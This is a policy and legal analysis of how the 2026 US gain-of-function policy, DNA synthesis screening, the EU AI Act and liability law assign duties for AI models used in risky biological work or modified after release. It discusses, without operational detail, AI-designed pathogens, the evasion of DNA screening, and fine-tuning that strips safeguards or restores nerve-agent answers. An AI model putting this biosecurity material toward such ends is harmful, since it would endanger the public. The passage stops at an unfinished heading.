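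### What the 2026 policy covers

The policy restricts dangerous gain-of-function research and international research of concern. In each category it bars federal funding for some projects and requires review of others.

| Research | Definition | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome, and could cause serious harm to society | Prohibited |
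| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Could potentially produce a listed outcome, and could cause serious harm to society | Possible after independent review |
| Involving a country or entity of concern | Takes place in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad under an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky international research | Could threaten health, safety or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible after a risk assessment |

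The listed outcomes are:

- making the agent's effects more harmful;
- disrupting useful immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
- increasing its stability, transmissibility or ability to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

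An outcome on this list matters only if there is also potential for serious harm to society, such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system. Likelihood then determines whether a project is banned or only subject to review. The policy counts an outcome as "potential" if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, but it does not define "substantial risk". According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that vague wording could complicate the rules. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other experts object to the restrictions themselves, out of concern that limits on carefully regulated research could weaken preparation for outbreaks.

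### Certification, penalties and start date

Before applying for federal money, the investigator must decide whether the project meets either gain-of-function definition and confirm the decision in writing. If the project might meet one, the investigator and a committee at the institution analyse its risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, the investigator and committee must also write a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research. A single government-wide review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

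The institution must have an official certify its applications. The agency checks the investigators' answers, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative ones each year. Without these audits, the system would depend on scientists reporting themselves. If a funded project unexpectedly looks like dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop at once and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

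An institution can lose its current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years, even if only one employee was at fault for the violation. Funding agreements must also state that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly lies to get its money.

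The policy takes effect in stages. The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' guidance to institutions by 17 November, which fits the mid-November start that Infection Control Today reported. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps potential gain-of-function projects paused until the agency has set its own requirements. A scientist with a borderline project may therefore have to wait during the changeover, with no review to apply for.

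### The clause on computational work

The policy deals with AI in one paragraph. It covers any proposal that includes plans to create or modify an agent in a way that meets either gain-of-function definition, even if the plans come from in silico research. Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", and this includes developing models and software and using them to design new forms of biological agents.

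The duties begin when someone plans to make something, before any laboratory work starts. A scientist who wants federal money to build a computer-designed virus has to declare the plan in the application.

It is less clear whether computational work is entirely outside the policy, because work can be covered without being prohibited. Institutions with federal life-science funding must evaluate all their life-science research against the definitions, and the policy's definition of life sciences includes genomics and bioinformatics. The best reading is that the investigator on a computational project still has to make the evaluation but can normally conclude that the project doesn't meet the definitions. The gain-of-function definitions cover research "with a biological agent", and a file is not a biological agent. However, the policy counts an "information hazard" as a possible harm to society,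 and a file could be one. Agencies should say in their guidance whether the policy covers computational work.

The exception for entities of concern depends on who does the work and where. A university could use federal money to train a virus-design model in Boston but not in Beijing, even if the data, model and designs were identical, because the 2025 order names China as an example of a country of concern. In this respect the clause resembles the end-user rules in export law.

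The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will also convene officials from several agencies to monitor developments involving both AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban. The policy gives the group no power to stop a project or demand information, and it has no equivalent of the 2024 policy's voluntary guidance on in silico research.

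### The virology laboratory, step by step

Suppose the laboratory belongs to an American university and has an NIH grant to study why a bird virus does not infect people. Its scientists fine-tune the hiring firm's model on virus sequences and their own results. The 2026 policy does not prohibit this, however capable the model becomes. If the university wanted to publish the fine-tuned weights, the closest thing to a restriction would be its general duty to avoid releasing information that compromises national security.

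Next, the model proposes a set of mutations and predicts that they would let the virus infect human cells. The clause still exempts this dangerous idea while it is only in a file. But the prediction can change the legal status of the next experiment. Making an arbitrary variant from thousands might carry only a remote chance of a dangerous result, and the policy disregards outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. Once a reliable model has singled out a variant, experts may see a non-trivial likelihood of that result, and making the variant would then be potential gain-of-function research. If the scientists make it to see whether it infects human cells, they are arguably seeking a listed outcome. Federal money could not then pay for the work if the virus could also cause serious harm to society.

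AI output can change how a laboratory experiment is classified even though the output itself is exempt. The policy has no test for how much weight a prediction deserves, which depends on the model's record. Few virologists would change their expectations because of a lightly adapted hiring tool, but more would because of a specialist model with many confirmed predictions. A prudent investigator would consult the institution's committee when such a model singled out a variant, although the clause does not clearly require it.

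If the scientists decide to make the virus, they must declare the plan and have it reviewed. They might reduce the risk by testing the altered protein on its own instead of in a live virus. The table shows how the duties under the policy would differ if a company without federal funding did the same work.

| Step | University laboratory with federal funding | Company without federal funding | Firm that sold the model |
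|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on pathogen data | Evaluate the project; no ban | None | None |
| Model designs a sequence | No clear duty | None | None |
| Plan to make the virus | Declare it; review or refusal of funding | Voluntary oversight | None |
| Dangerous result appears | Stop and report within 24 hours | Voluntary oversight | None |

### Private money and model developers

A university with federal life-science funding must have a way to identify dangerous projects funded by private donations and report them to its main federal funder every year. The ban itself covers only federal money. The policy encourages companies that take no federal money to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that ignoring this advice may affect their future eligibility for federal funds.

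The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, along with a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the government's powers. The 2026 policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research requires further legislation, and it leaves the options to a working group.

The federal select agent regulations apply regardless of funding. They control who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, but they rely on a list, which may not cover a newly designed virus. NIH is also rewriting its laboratory safety rules, which currently concern recombinant and synthetic genetic material. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to all biohazards. That would strengthen laboratory safety without adding duties for whoever trained the model.

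The 2026 policy imposes no duties on anyone merely for developing a model. A company that sells a model for designing viruses is in the same position as the hiring firm, unless it seeks federal money for life-science research. The EU might not be stricter with a university, because the AI Act exempts models that scientists develop and use solely for research.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

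A laboratory that wants to make a virus from a designed sequence will often order the DNA from a commercial supplier. The supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes a White House framework for this screening. The framework also covers purchases of benchtop machines that make genetic material on site.

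Screening is useful because it happens after a sequence is designed and before the buyer receives the material, and the supplier does not need to know which model produced the sequence. But the federal requirement again depends on funding. The 2025 order requires agencies that fund life-science research to ensure that synthetic genetic material comes from suppliers that follow the framework. A privately funded buyer can choose a supplier that does not follow it.

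The order also required a revised framework within 90 days and a plan for screening outside federally funded research. NTI, a non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the stronger screening in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* but warned that other parts of the order threatened crucial research. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The proposal would put the duties on DNA suppliers rather than AI companies, but the signatories are right that a voluntary check is easy to avoid.

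AI also makes screening harder. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reports that existing screening tools could not reliably detect proteins of concern that had been redesigned with AI software. Updated tools did much better, particularly on the versions most likely to work. Still, screening by resemblance works best against someone copying a known pathogen and worst against wholly new designs, which the in silico clause leaves anyone free to produce.

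### Whether to check the bench or the model

One argument for regulating laboratory work rather than computational design is that a digital file cannot infect anyone. Many computer designs also fail when made in the laboratory, and the same methods help scientists develop vaccines and drugs. Reviewing every computational project would take a great deal of scientists' time. Laboratories also already have safety staff and funders who can withdraw funding.

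Misuse also takes practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with help from AI models or with the internet alone. Together, the tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus from genetic material. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

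Models have improved since then. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold for biology, which covers help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Anthropic's findings are assessments of its own products rather than laboratory trials with novices, but they make it unsafe to rely on the 2025 result for current models.

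The case for regulating the model is that one developer may supply thousands of laboratories, including private and foreign ones that no American funder oversees. Grant conditions also do not reach people planning an attack, who will not apply for NIH funding. The developer of a hosted model can refuse requests and watch for misuse, and may be the last single actor able to do so. The argument is weaker for published weights because outsiders can cheaply remove the safeguards, as OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss showed.

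Neither kind of evidence covers the model in the virology example, either. The novices used general-purpose models and Anthropic assessed its own, whereas the laboratory has fine-tuned a model on pathogen data, some of which nobody else has. The usual objections to checking the model are much weaker here because the university is a single, identifiable actor that holds the data, takes federal money and must soon have a committee able to judge the risk. Asking that committee to review the few models trained on such data before anyone publishes the weights would burden very little ordinary computational biology.

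## Who owes what after a model changes category

In the virology example, the university keeps its duties whichever model its scientists use. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a change of purpose or a substantial modification can make a customer the provider of a high-risk system in place of the company that sold it. The customer then has to prove that a product it did not build meets the legal requirements. Articles 25(2) and 25(4) determine whose help it can demand. EU legislators rewrote both in July 2026. Both start to apply with the other high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

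### What the first provider hands over

Under Article 25(2), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's AI Act site, the company that first supplied the system stops being the provider "of that specific AI system". It remains the provider of the copies that other customers use. It must cooperate closely with the new provider and give the information, technical access and other help that the new provider needs, especially for the conformity assessment. The 2024 version of the Act had only this general wording. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added three things that the duty includes where relevant:

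- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's duties;
- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

If a retailer adapts a tool for ranking shop applicants so that it also assesses staff for promotion, the vendor would have to share its accuracy tests, warn the retailer if it knows that the tool gives lower scores to people with career breaks, and let the retailer run trial files through the software. The vendor would probably not have to test the tool on promotions itself, since the retailer chose that use.

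The duty to make information available is harder to apply if the first product was not high-risk. The vendor of an office assistant never had to write the technical documentation required for high-risk systems, so it may have little to hand over. "Making available" most naturally refers to existing documents, so the new provider would have to do most of the testing itself, using the access it receives.

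Some hiring tools will have the same problem. According to Recital 39 of the amending act, the exemption for systems already on sale at the start date also covers identical units supplied later, so an employer that buys such a tool in 2029 and repurposes it may find that the vendor never prepared the file the employer needs.

Article 25 does not specify how quickly the first provider must respond or whether it may charge for its help. It also protects trade secrets, which gives a reluctant provider a reason to share less information.

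The original provider may not know that it has been replaced. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. By contrast, an ordinary deployer must report serious incidents to the provider. A new provider that understands its legal position will contact the original provider when it needs documents, but a company that has become a provider without realising it will not ask for them.

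### The exclusion that ends the duty to help

A first provider does not have to help the new provider if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exclusion means that none of Article 25(2) applies, including the sentence that ends the first company's role as provider. Recital 86 supports the more sensible reading that only the duty to help disappears. The exclusion also covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so the vendor of a hiring tool, which is high-risk from the start, cannot rely on it.

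The exclusion fits awkwardly with the draft guidelines on classification. The European Commission's draft already treats a broadly applicable product as high-risk unless its seller consistently rules out high-risk uses. Suppose three vendors sell similar chat assistants, and a customer of each uses the product to rank job applicants. The draft guidelines would produce these results:

| Vendor's position on high-risk uses | Status of the assistant when sold | Provider of the ranking system | Help owed under Article 25(2) |
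|---|---|---|---|
| Rules them out in every document | Not high-risk | Customer | None |
| Rules them out in its terms but advertises to HR departments | High-risk | Vendor | None needed; the vendor has all the provider's duties |
| Says nothing | High-risk | Vendor | None needed; the vendor has all the provider's duties |

On this approach, the vendor of a general-purpose assistant would almost never have to help a new provider after a change of purpose, because the vendor either excluded high-risk uses well enough to escape the duty or was the provider all along. The duty would apply mainly to narrow products, such as a program for sorting customer complaints whose seller did not think to mention recruitment.

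That is a strange outcome for a duty that legislators had just spelled out in more detail, and a good argument against treating a vendor's silence as an intention to sell a high-risk system. DLA Piper starts from the narrower reading of intended purpose, under which a silent vendor's customer becomes the provider and Article 25(2) entitles the customer to the vendor's help.

A customer that ignores a vendor's clear exclusion is in the worst position, because it has all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25(2) to the vendor's documents. This is reasonable if the customer deliberately chose the excluded use, but harsh if a few employees gradually turned the assistant into a ranking tool.

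Schnurr notes that the Act does not settle where an exclusion must appear, or whether the vendor must back it with technical safeguards. The Commission could sensibly apply one standard both to classifying the product and to deciding whether the vendor may refuse help. A vendor whose exclusion is too weak to keep its product out of the high-risk category should not be able to use it to refuse help.

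### Written agreements with suppliers

Many companies that become providers will have built their system from other firms' products. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for it to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give.

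The words "AI model" are new. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the negotiations that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The new wording probably clarifies the law more than it changes it, because the open-source exception already referred to general-purpose models as if they were components.

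That exception frees anyone who publishes tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence. If the hiring firm uses an open-source program to extract text from CVs, the program's publisher owes it nothing, but the developer that published the model's weights is not exempt.

The developer of an openly licensed model without systemic risk does not have to prepare the standard documentation for companies that build on it. But Article 25(4) still requires the developer to agree on tailored help for any company that uses the model in a high-risk system.

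It is also unclear how a developer can make a written agreement with someone who only downloads a file. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes that the duty arise only if the supplier has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. The hiring firm could then demand nothing from the model's developer unless it had, for example, bought technical support for its tool. Legislators refused to exempt open general-purpose models, but under this proposal their refusal would have little practical effect. A better compromise would let the developer publish standard terms stating what information it supplies, and a company would accept those terms by using the model.

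Schnurr's proposal is more convincing for suppliers that cannot know about the high-risk use. If an AI agent consults a search engine while assessing an applicant, the search company has supplied a service and has no open-source exemption. But the connection is momentary, and the company does not know what the agent is doing.

Long supply chains cause a separate difficulty. Microsoft's Copilot assistant uses OpenAI's models, so a company that builds a hiring tool on Copilot may have no contract with OpenAI. Schnurr recommends that each supplier collect the information it needs from the one before it. This follows existing commercial relationships and avoids dozens of separate agreements. But Article 25(4) barely addresses what suppliers owe one another, so a model developer could refuse Microsoft's request for information. The direct-contract rule would also let a developer reduce its duties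 by selling only through intermediaries, which would suit some of the companies that supported Schnurr's series.

A supplier does not have to answer every question. Schnurr would limit requests to information necessary for a specific legal duty, and allow broader requests about components that affect the system's risks more. The hiring firm could reasonably ask how the model's accuracy varies between languages, because the Act requires its tool to be accurate, but it would have a much weaker claim to the full training data.

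Article 25(5), which protects trade secrets, refers to paragraphs 2 and 3 but not to paragraph 4, although Recital 88 extends the same protection to suppliers. A supplier could let a trusted third party check its most sensitive material instead of giving it to the provider. Schnurr points out that Article 25(4), which covers what the provider receives, gives no clear basis for sending that material to a regulator instead.

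Article 25(4) lacks the exclusion in Article 25(2), so a customer with no right to help under Article 25(2) might claim it under Article 25(4). Schnurr would respect a supplier's clear ban on high-risk uses unless the supplier's own conduct, such as marketing to HR departments, showed that it had accepted them. This is fair, because a customer that breaks its contract should not gain a right to further cooperation.

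At least some companies can be fined for refusing to help. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission's AI Office sole power to supervise most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. The office can fine these providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. They include OpenAI, which makes both ChatGPT and its models. The hiring firm built on another company's model, so a national authority supervises it.

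### The fine-tuned model that nobody has to document

The model developer must also document the model, whether or not it is put to a high-risk use. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, in a copy published by PPC Land (2025), providers of general-purpose models must keep this documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the authorities.

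*General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes the information as covering the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII of the Act lists items such as intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, and the data used in training. The list does not include how the model treats older applicants' CVs, so the hiring firm needs either an agreement under Article 25(4) or its own tests to find that out.

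Fine-tuning a model makes part of the developer's documentation wrong, because the documentation describes the model as released. A firm that fine-tunes a model with more than a third of the original training compute normally has to document its changes. Orrick observes that below this threshold, neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines make anyone responsible for documenting them.

The more realistic conclusion is that nobody has the duty, although Orrick reads the silence as implicitly leaving it with the original developer. The developer's duties do continue throughout the model's life, and the official templates ask for information about modified versions. But the Commission's account of a model's life includes only development by the provider or on its behalf, and a developer that published its weights has no way to learn about thousands of strangers' versions.

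Orrick suggests that, under an exception drawn from the EU's general product rules, a modifier that sells the model under its own name might become a provider even without significantly changing it. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model. Most commercial modifiers use their own brand, so the exception would make the one-third threshold almost irrelevant.

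The gap will close for the hiring tool in December 2027. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation of a high-risk system must explain how its provider used and modified pre-trained components. The gap remains for ordinary products. Thomson Reuters' inexpensive change of values made its model score much lower on a safety test. If a firm made a similar change and passed the result to a chatbot company, that company would find no warning in the original documentation, and the Act would not require the firm to give one.

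A developer that licenses its model commercially can use the contract to find out how customers modify the model. Orrick recommends clauses that require customers to report fine-tuning promptly, provide documentation, allow audits, pay for updates to regulatory filings and compensate the developer for fines they cause. The developer can also restrict the kinds of changes customers make.

These clauses work poorly for open models. They could make a model lose its open-source status, although the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions for safety. The developer in the hypothetical case has no exemption to lose, but it cannot make anonymous downloaders report to it.

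A customer that fine-tunes a model repeatedly should also keep a running total of its training. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether one firm's successive rounds count together towards the threshold.

### Who compensates an injured person

The AI Act does not decide who pays damages, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 does for some injuries. It covers products supplied after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products supplied earlier remain under the 1985 directive. The injured person does not have to prove fault, only that a defect in the product caused the damage. The new directive expressly treats software as a product.

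Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If product-safety law already defines a substantial modification, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, that definition applies. Otherwise the change must be unforeseen and must create a hazard or increase the risk, much as in the Blue Guide. Compute plays no part in this test, so fine-tuning that costs a few dollars could make a firm liable as a manufacturer even if the compute used is thousands of times below the one-third threshold.

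If a company fine-tunes a published model to advise care-home staff on medicine doses, and a resident dies after a wrong answer, the family can sue the company as manufacturer. The company has a defence if it proves that the defect lies in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This is easier to prove for machines. If a workshop fits a new guard to a press and the motor fails, the workshop can show that it never touched the motor. But fine-tuning may alter every parameter in a model, so no part is clearly unaffected.

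The family may also sue the developer as the maker of a defective component. The developer would reply that the fine-tuning caused the defect. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that publishes weights to attract customers for its other services may not qualify for this exclusion. If both are liable, the family can recover the full amount from either.

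Much depends on whether the modification was within the developer's control. Under the directive, this includes changes that a manufacturer authorises or consents to. A developer that runs a customer's fine-tuning on its own servers probably has such control. A developer that releases a model under an open licence letting anyone modify it might too, which would make it responsible for strangers' changes. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of components merely by failing to prohibit them. An open licence goes further by expressly permitting changes, but courts may hesitate to treat such a general permission as consent to a particular dangerous modification.

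No contract can exclude liability to the injured person. A ban on high-risk uses may therefore free a vendor from helping under Article 25(2) without protecting it from a claim. The ban would still be useful evidence that the vendor could not reasonably have foreseen the use.

The directive does little for a rejected job applicant. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Its recitals exclude discrimination and purely financial loss as grounds for a claim. The applicant has to rely on equal-treatment and data protection law, usually in a claim against the employer. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI.

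American courts may hold companies further up the supply chain liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant proceed against the maker of the screening software on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. That theory fits the software maker well, but not the developer of the model inside the software, because the developer doesn't screen applicants on an employer's behalf.

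### Modifiers under Californian and Colorado law

California's law on training-data transparency, AB 2013, already addresses part of the documentation gap in the EU rules. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to developers of generative AI for public use. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system also counts as a developer, and substantial modification includes fine-tuning that materially changes the system's functionality or performance. Developers must publish a summary of the data they used, including its sources and whether it contains personal information or synthetic material.

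A firm that fine-tunes a chatbot with very little compute would have no duty as a model provider in the EU, but in California it would have to describe its training data if the fine-tuning materially changed the chatbot's performance. The Californian test is better at finding consequential changes but harder to apply in advance, because the firm has to judge how its training has affected the model. California's duty is also lighter, because a list of data sources would not reveal that a model had become less safe, and the statute has no penalty of its own.

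Colorado went further in 2024 with SB 24-205, a law on discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. A company that deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination would have counted as its developer. The company would then have had to use reasonable care to protect people from that risk and give its customers documentation. This test is more closely tied to the danger than compute or performance is. It would have covered a fine-tuned hiring model that posed such a new risk, however little training the fine-tuning involved.

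Colorado's original law never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original rule on modifiers is useful as a model for drafting but creates no duties for the hiring firm.

### Duties that follow the item or stay with the institution

Export law has no equivalent of a new provider who replaces the old one. American controls follow the item, so the research institute is responsible for getting any licence needed to pass on the hiring model. The firm does not have to supply technical documentation to help the institute comply. For most items on the control list, American exporters must state on the invoice that export restrictions apply. Unlisted items generally need no such notice, so the firm might not tell the institute that American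 law still covers its copy.

The US rules on dangerous biological research instead keep the duties with the funded institution. As under the AI Act, the difficulty is getting information. A university committee deciding how much to trust a model's prediction about a virus needs to know how often the model's earlier predictions were right. The 2026 policy does not require the firm that sold the model to provide this information, so the university should demand the test results before it buys.

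The table applies these rules to the invented case, on the assumption that the firm is American and sells its tool in the EU, that the institute is in China, and that the laboratory belongs to an American university with federal funding.

| Party | Duties under the AI Act | Main duties under other law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the published model | Now: documentation for companies that build on the model, and the systemic-risk duties. From December 2027: a written agreement with the firm, if a download is enough to require one | Possible liability for injuries caused by a defective model |
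| The hiring firm | None as a model provider. From December 2027: all the provider's duties for the hiring tool | Export licence if it knows of a prohibited use or user; liability as manufacturer for injuries |
| Employer that uses the tool as sold | From December 2027: a deployer's duties, such as overseeing the tool, keeping logs and informing applicants | Equal-treatment and data protection law |
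| Employer that adapts the tool for promotions | From December 2027: the provider's duties; the firm must hand over documentation, known limitations and test access | The same, plus possible liability as manufacturer |
| Defence ministry that sifts intelligence reports | None while the use is exclusively for defence or national security | Its contract with the firm; a US licence for some transfers |
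| Research institute in China | None, unless people in the EU use the results | A US licence for some re-exports and for a new weapons or military-intelligence use |
| Virology laboratory | None, unless people in the EU use the results | Declare plans to make a potentially dangerous virus; stop and report unexpected results |

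## Proposals for attaching duties to modified and redeployed models

Under the current EU rules, a firm that cheaply makes a model more dangerous may owe nothing for the change, while an employer that gives an unaltered chat assistant a new task can take on all the duties of a provider. Researchers and legislators have proposed several better ways to attach duties. Three invented cases help to compare them:

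- **The chemistry model.** A small firm fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on a few thousand examples so that paint manufacturers can plan experiments with it. The model also becomes able to give usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and the firm does not notice.
- **The repurposed assistant.** An employer buys a general chat assistant for office work and later uses it to rank job applicants, with no technical change.
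- **The downloaded model.** A developer publishes a model's weights. A stranger removes the safeguards and runs the model as an anonymous chat service, which the developer cannot see.

### A risk check alongside the compute threshold

Hacker and Holweg reject two simpler rules before proposing their own. One would treat all fine-tuning as a substantial modification unless thorough tests showed that the model's risks had not materially changed. That fits the AI Act's focus on risk, but many small companies could not do the testing. The other would use the one-third compute threshold alone, which misses harmful training that uses little compute.

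Their own test keeps the threshold and adds a "consequence scan", a short structured assessment of whom a modification could harm and how. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique for ranking possible failures by severity, likelihood and how easy they are to detect. A firm would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan found a major risk. A new systemic risk would trigger the systemic-risk duties, while other major risks would trigger only the ordinary duties of a model provider.

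These proposals would scale a firm's duties to the size of its modification, where present rules impose either full duties or none. A firm that made a substantial modification would have to evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change, while one that made a minor modification would only have to document it and keep its analysis of the consequences.

Hacker and Holweg propose running the same tests on the original and modified models to determine who caused a fault. For example, if a modified chatbot that assesses car insurance applicants discriminates against some of them, the original developer would be responsible if the original model does the same. Otherwise, the modifier would be responsible. Developers could deposit their original models in a voluntary repository. Those that did not could face a presumption that their model was at fault, which they could rebut with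 documents or by showing the model to a neutral third party. This presumption would need new legislation. A separate voluntary register would record the main features of modified models.

The presumption gives developers a good reason to take part. Modifiers would gain little from their register beyond a reputation for openness, so careless modifiers would probably not join it.

Hacker and Holweg also want regulation and liability law to share one definition of a modifier, so that whoever becomes a new provider also becomes the manufacturer in product liability law. Companies would then have to analyse each change only once. But a mistake in the regulatory test would also affect who is liable for compensation, and it can be reasonable to excuse a small firm from paperwork while still making it pay for an injury.

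The scan is a forecast, which is a serious weakness for the chemistry model. Hacker and Holweg expect well-curated industrial data to raise no major concerns, so the firm could complete the scan honestly and find none. They would also treat a change as insubstantial if it increased only one kind of risk and reduced several others that mattered more to the product's purpose. On that reading, making a paint assistant better at its job might count as an insubstantial change even if the assistant also learned to help with nerve agents, although they list biochemical danger among the risks that should count. An exception for severe risks would fix this.

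They consider a company a high-risk provider as soon as its HR department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if staff check the results by hand. Schnurr finds the status of comparable everyday use much less clear. The stricter rule is easy to state, but it would give a company a provider's duties because one employee took a shortcut.

### Rules for modifiers or for the original developer

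In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung compare placing duties on those who modify a model with requiring its original developer to limit what modifiers can do. They also consider adding no new rules and relying on voluntary guidance and tort law, the general law of compensation for harm.

Rules that apply directly to people who modify models would let a regulator act against the person who made a model dangerous. But Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 of them, many apparently modified versions of others. Supervising so many modifiers would be very expensive, and compliance costs would burden start-ups most. Many modifiers also know too little about the original model to find the risks they have created.

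There are far fewer original developers, and they have more money and expertise. Hacker and Holweg make a similar point about models that write code: it is cheaper for one company to act at the source than for a thousand to act downstream. Williams and colleagues list several duties that a law could impose on the original developer:

- testing before release whether likely modifications would make the model dangerous;
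- leaving a safety margin for those modifications;
- vetting customers before letting them fine-tune the model;
- watching for training on weapons data and cutting off customers who attempt it;
- blocking or checking any fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original compute.

These duties could backfire if cautious developers banned modification or stored their customers' conversations for long periods. A company could also evade them by moving forbidden training to a subsidiary if the law covered only the parent. Vetting and monitoring are impractical for open models, since anyone can download them without the developer's permission.

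Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now and duties on original developers once governments regulate them. If harm continued, they would add direct duties for a small group of modifiers. These duties would cover a modifier only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly and significantly weakened its safeguards or had other reasons to think the change could create an unacceptable risk.

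Those reasons could include a warning from the developer, much better performance on dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute. For compute, they suggest a threshold starting at perhaps 10% of the level at which original models become subject to regulation. If that level were 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^24 FLOP, about twice what Thomson Reuters used for its specialist training. A covered modifier would register the change and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken measures to reduce the risk.

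This design spares nearly all ordinary firms, but it depends on what the modifier knows. The chemistry firm might escape the duties because it did not intend to weaken any safeguard and never tested for nerve agents. Williams and colleagues themselves cite a study in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened models' safety training. The developer's duties can partly close this gap. If the developer had tested for the problem and warned that training on chemical data could restore dangerous answers, the firm could hardly claim it had no reason to worry.

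Williams and colleagues also suggest exempting modifiers when the developer has shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. A developer would need evidence like OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, in which the company trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, though such results may not hold as attack methods change.

Researchers found surprisingly few verified cases of modified models causing harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause. This scarcity is a reason to wait before regulating small firms, but a weaker one when the possible harm is a chemical attack, because the first verified case could be a disaster.

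The repurposed assistant is outside the scope of their article, which does not consider people who use a model as it is.

### Duties on large developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating any company whose spending passes a threshold, such as $1 billion a year, which would avoid the question of when a changed model counts as a new one. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug manufacturer seldom does anything that makes a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

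Some risks do not come from any single model. A foreign state might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A company might also own one model that can act independently but knows no dangerous biology, and a weaker model that knows some. Together they could be more dangerous than either alone, and a rule based on assessing each model separately would not cover this added risk.

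This approach suits developers that constantly update their own models, because no update would raise the question of whether the duties still apply. It is much less useful when others modify a model. Thomson Reuters' whole programme cost about $40 million, one twenty-fifth of the amount that triggers the duties, and the chemistry firm would spend far less, so neither would have any duties. The original developer would have duties if it was large enough, and these could include testing how outsiders might modify its models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the requirements open.

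The downloaded model would be covered only if it came from a company that spends heavily. A small company that built a strong model cheaply, for example by training it on a better model's answers, could publish the weights without these duties. Nobody would have a new duty for the repurposed assistant. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that gap because their scheme addresses the risks of the most advanced AI, and they do not want it to replace every other rule.

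### The bills before the US Congress

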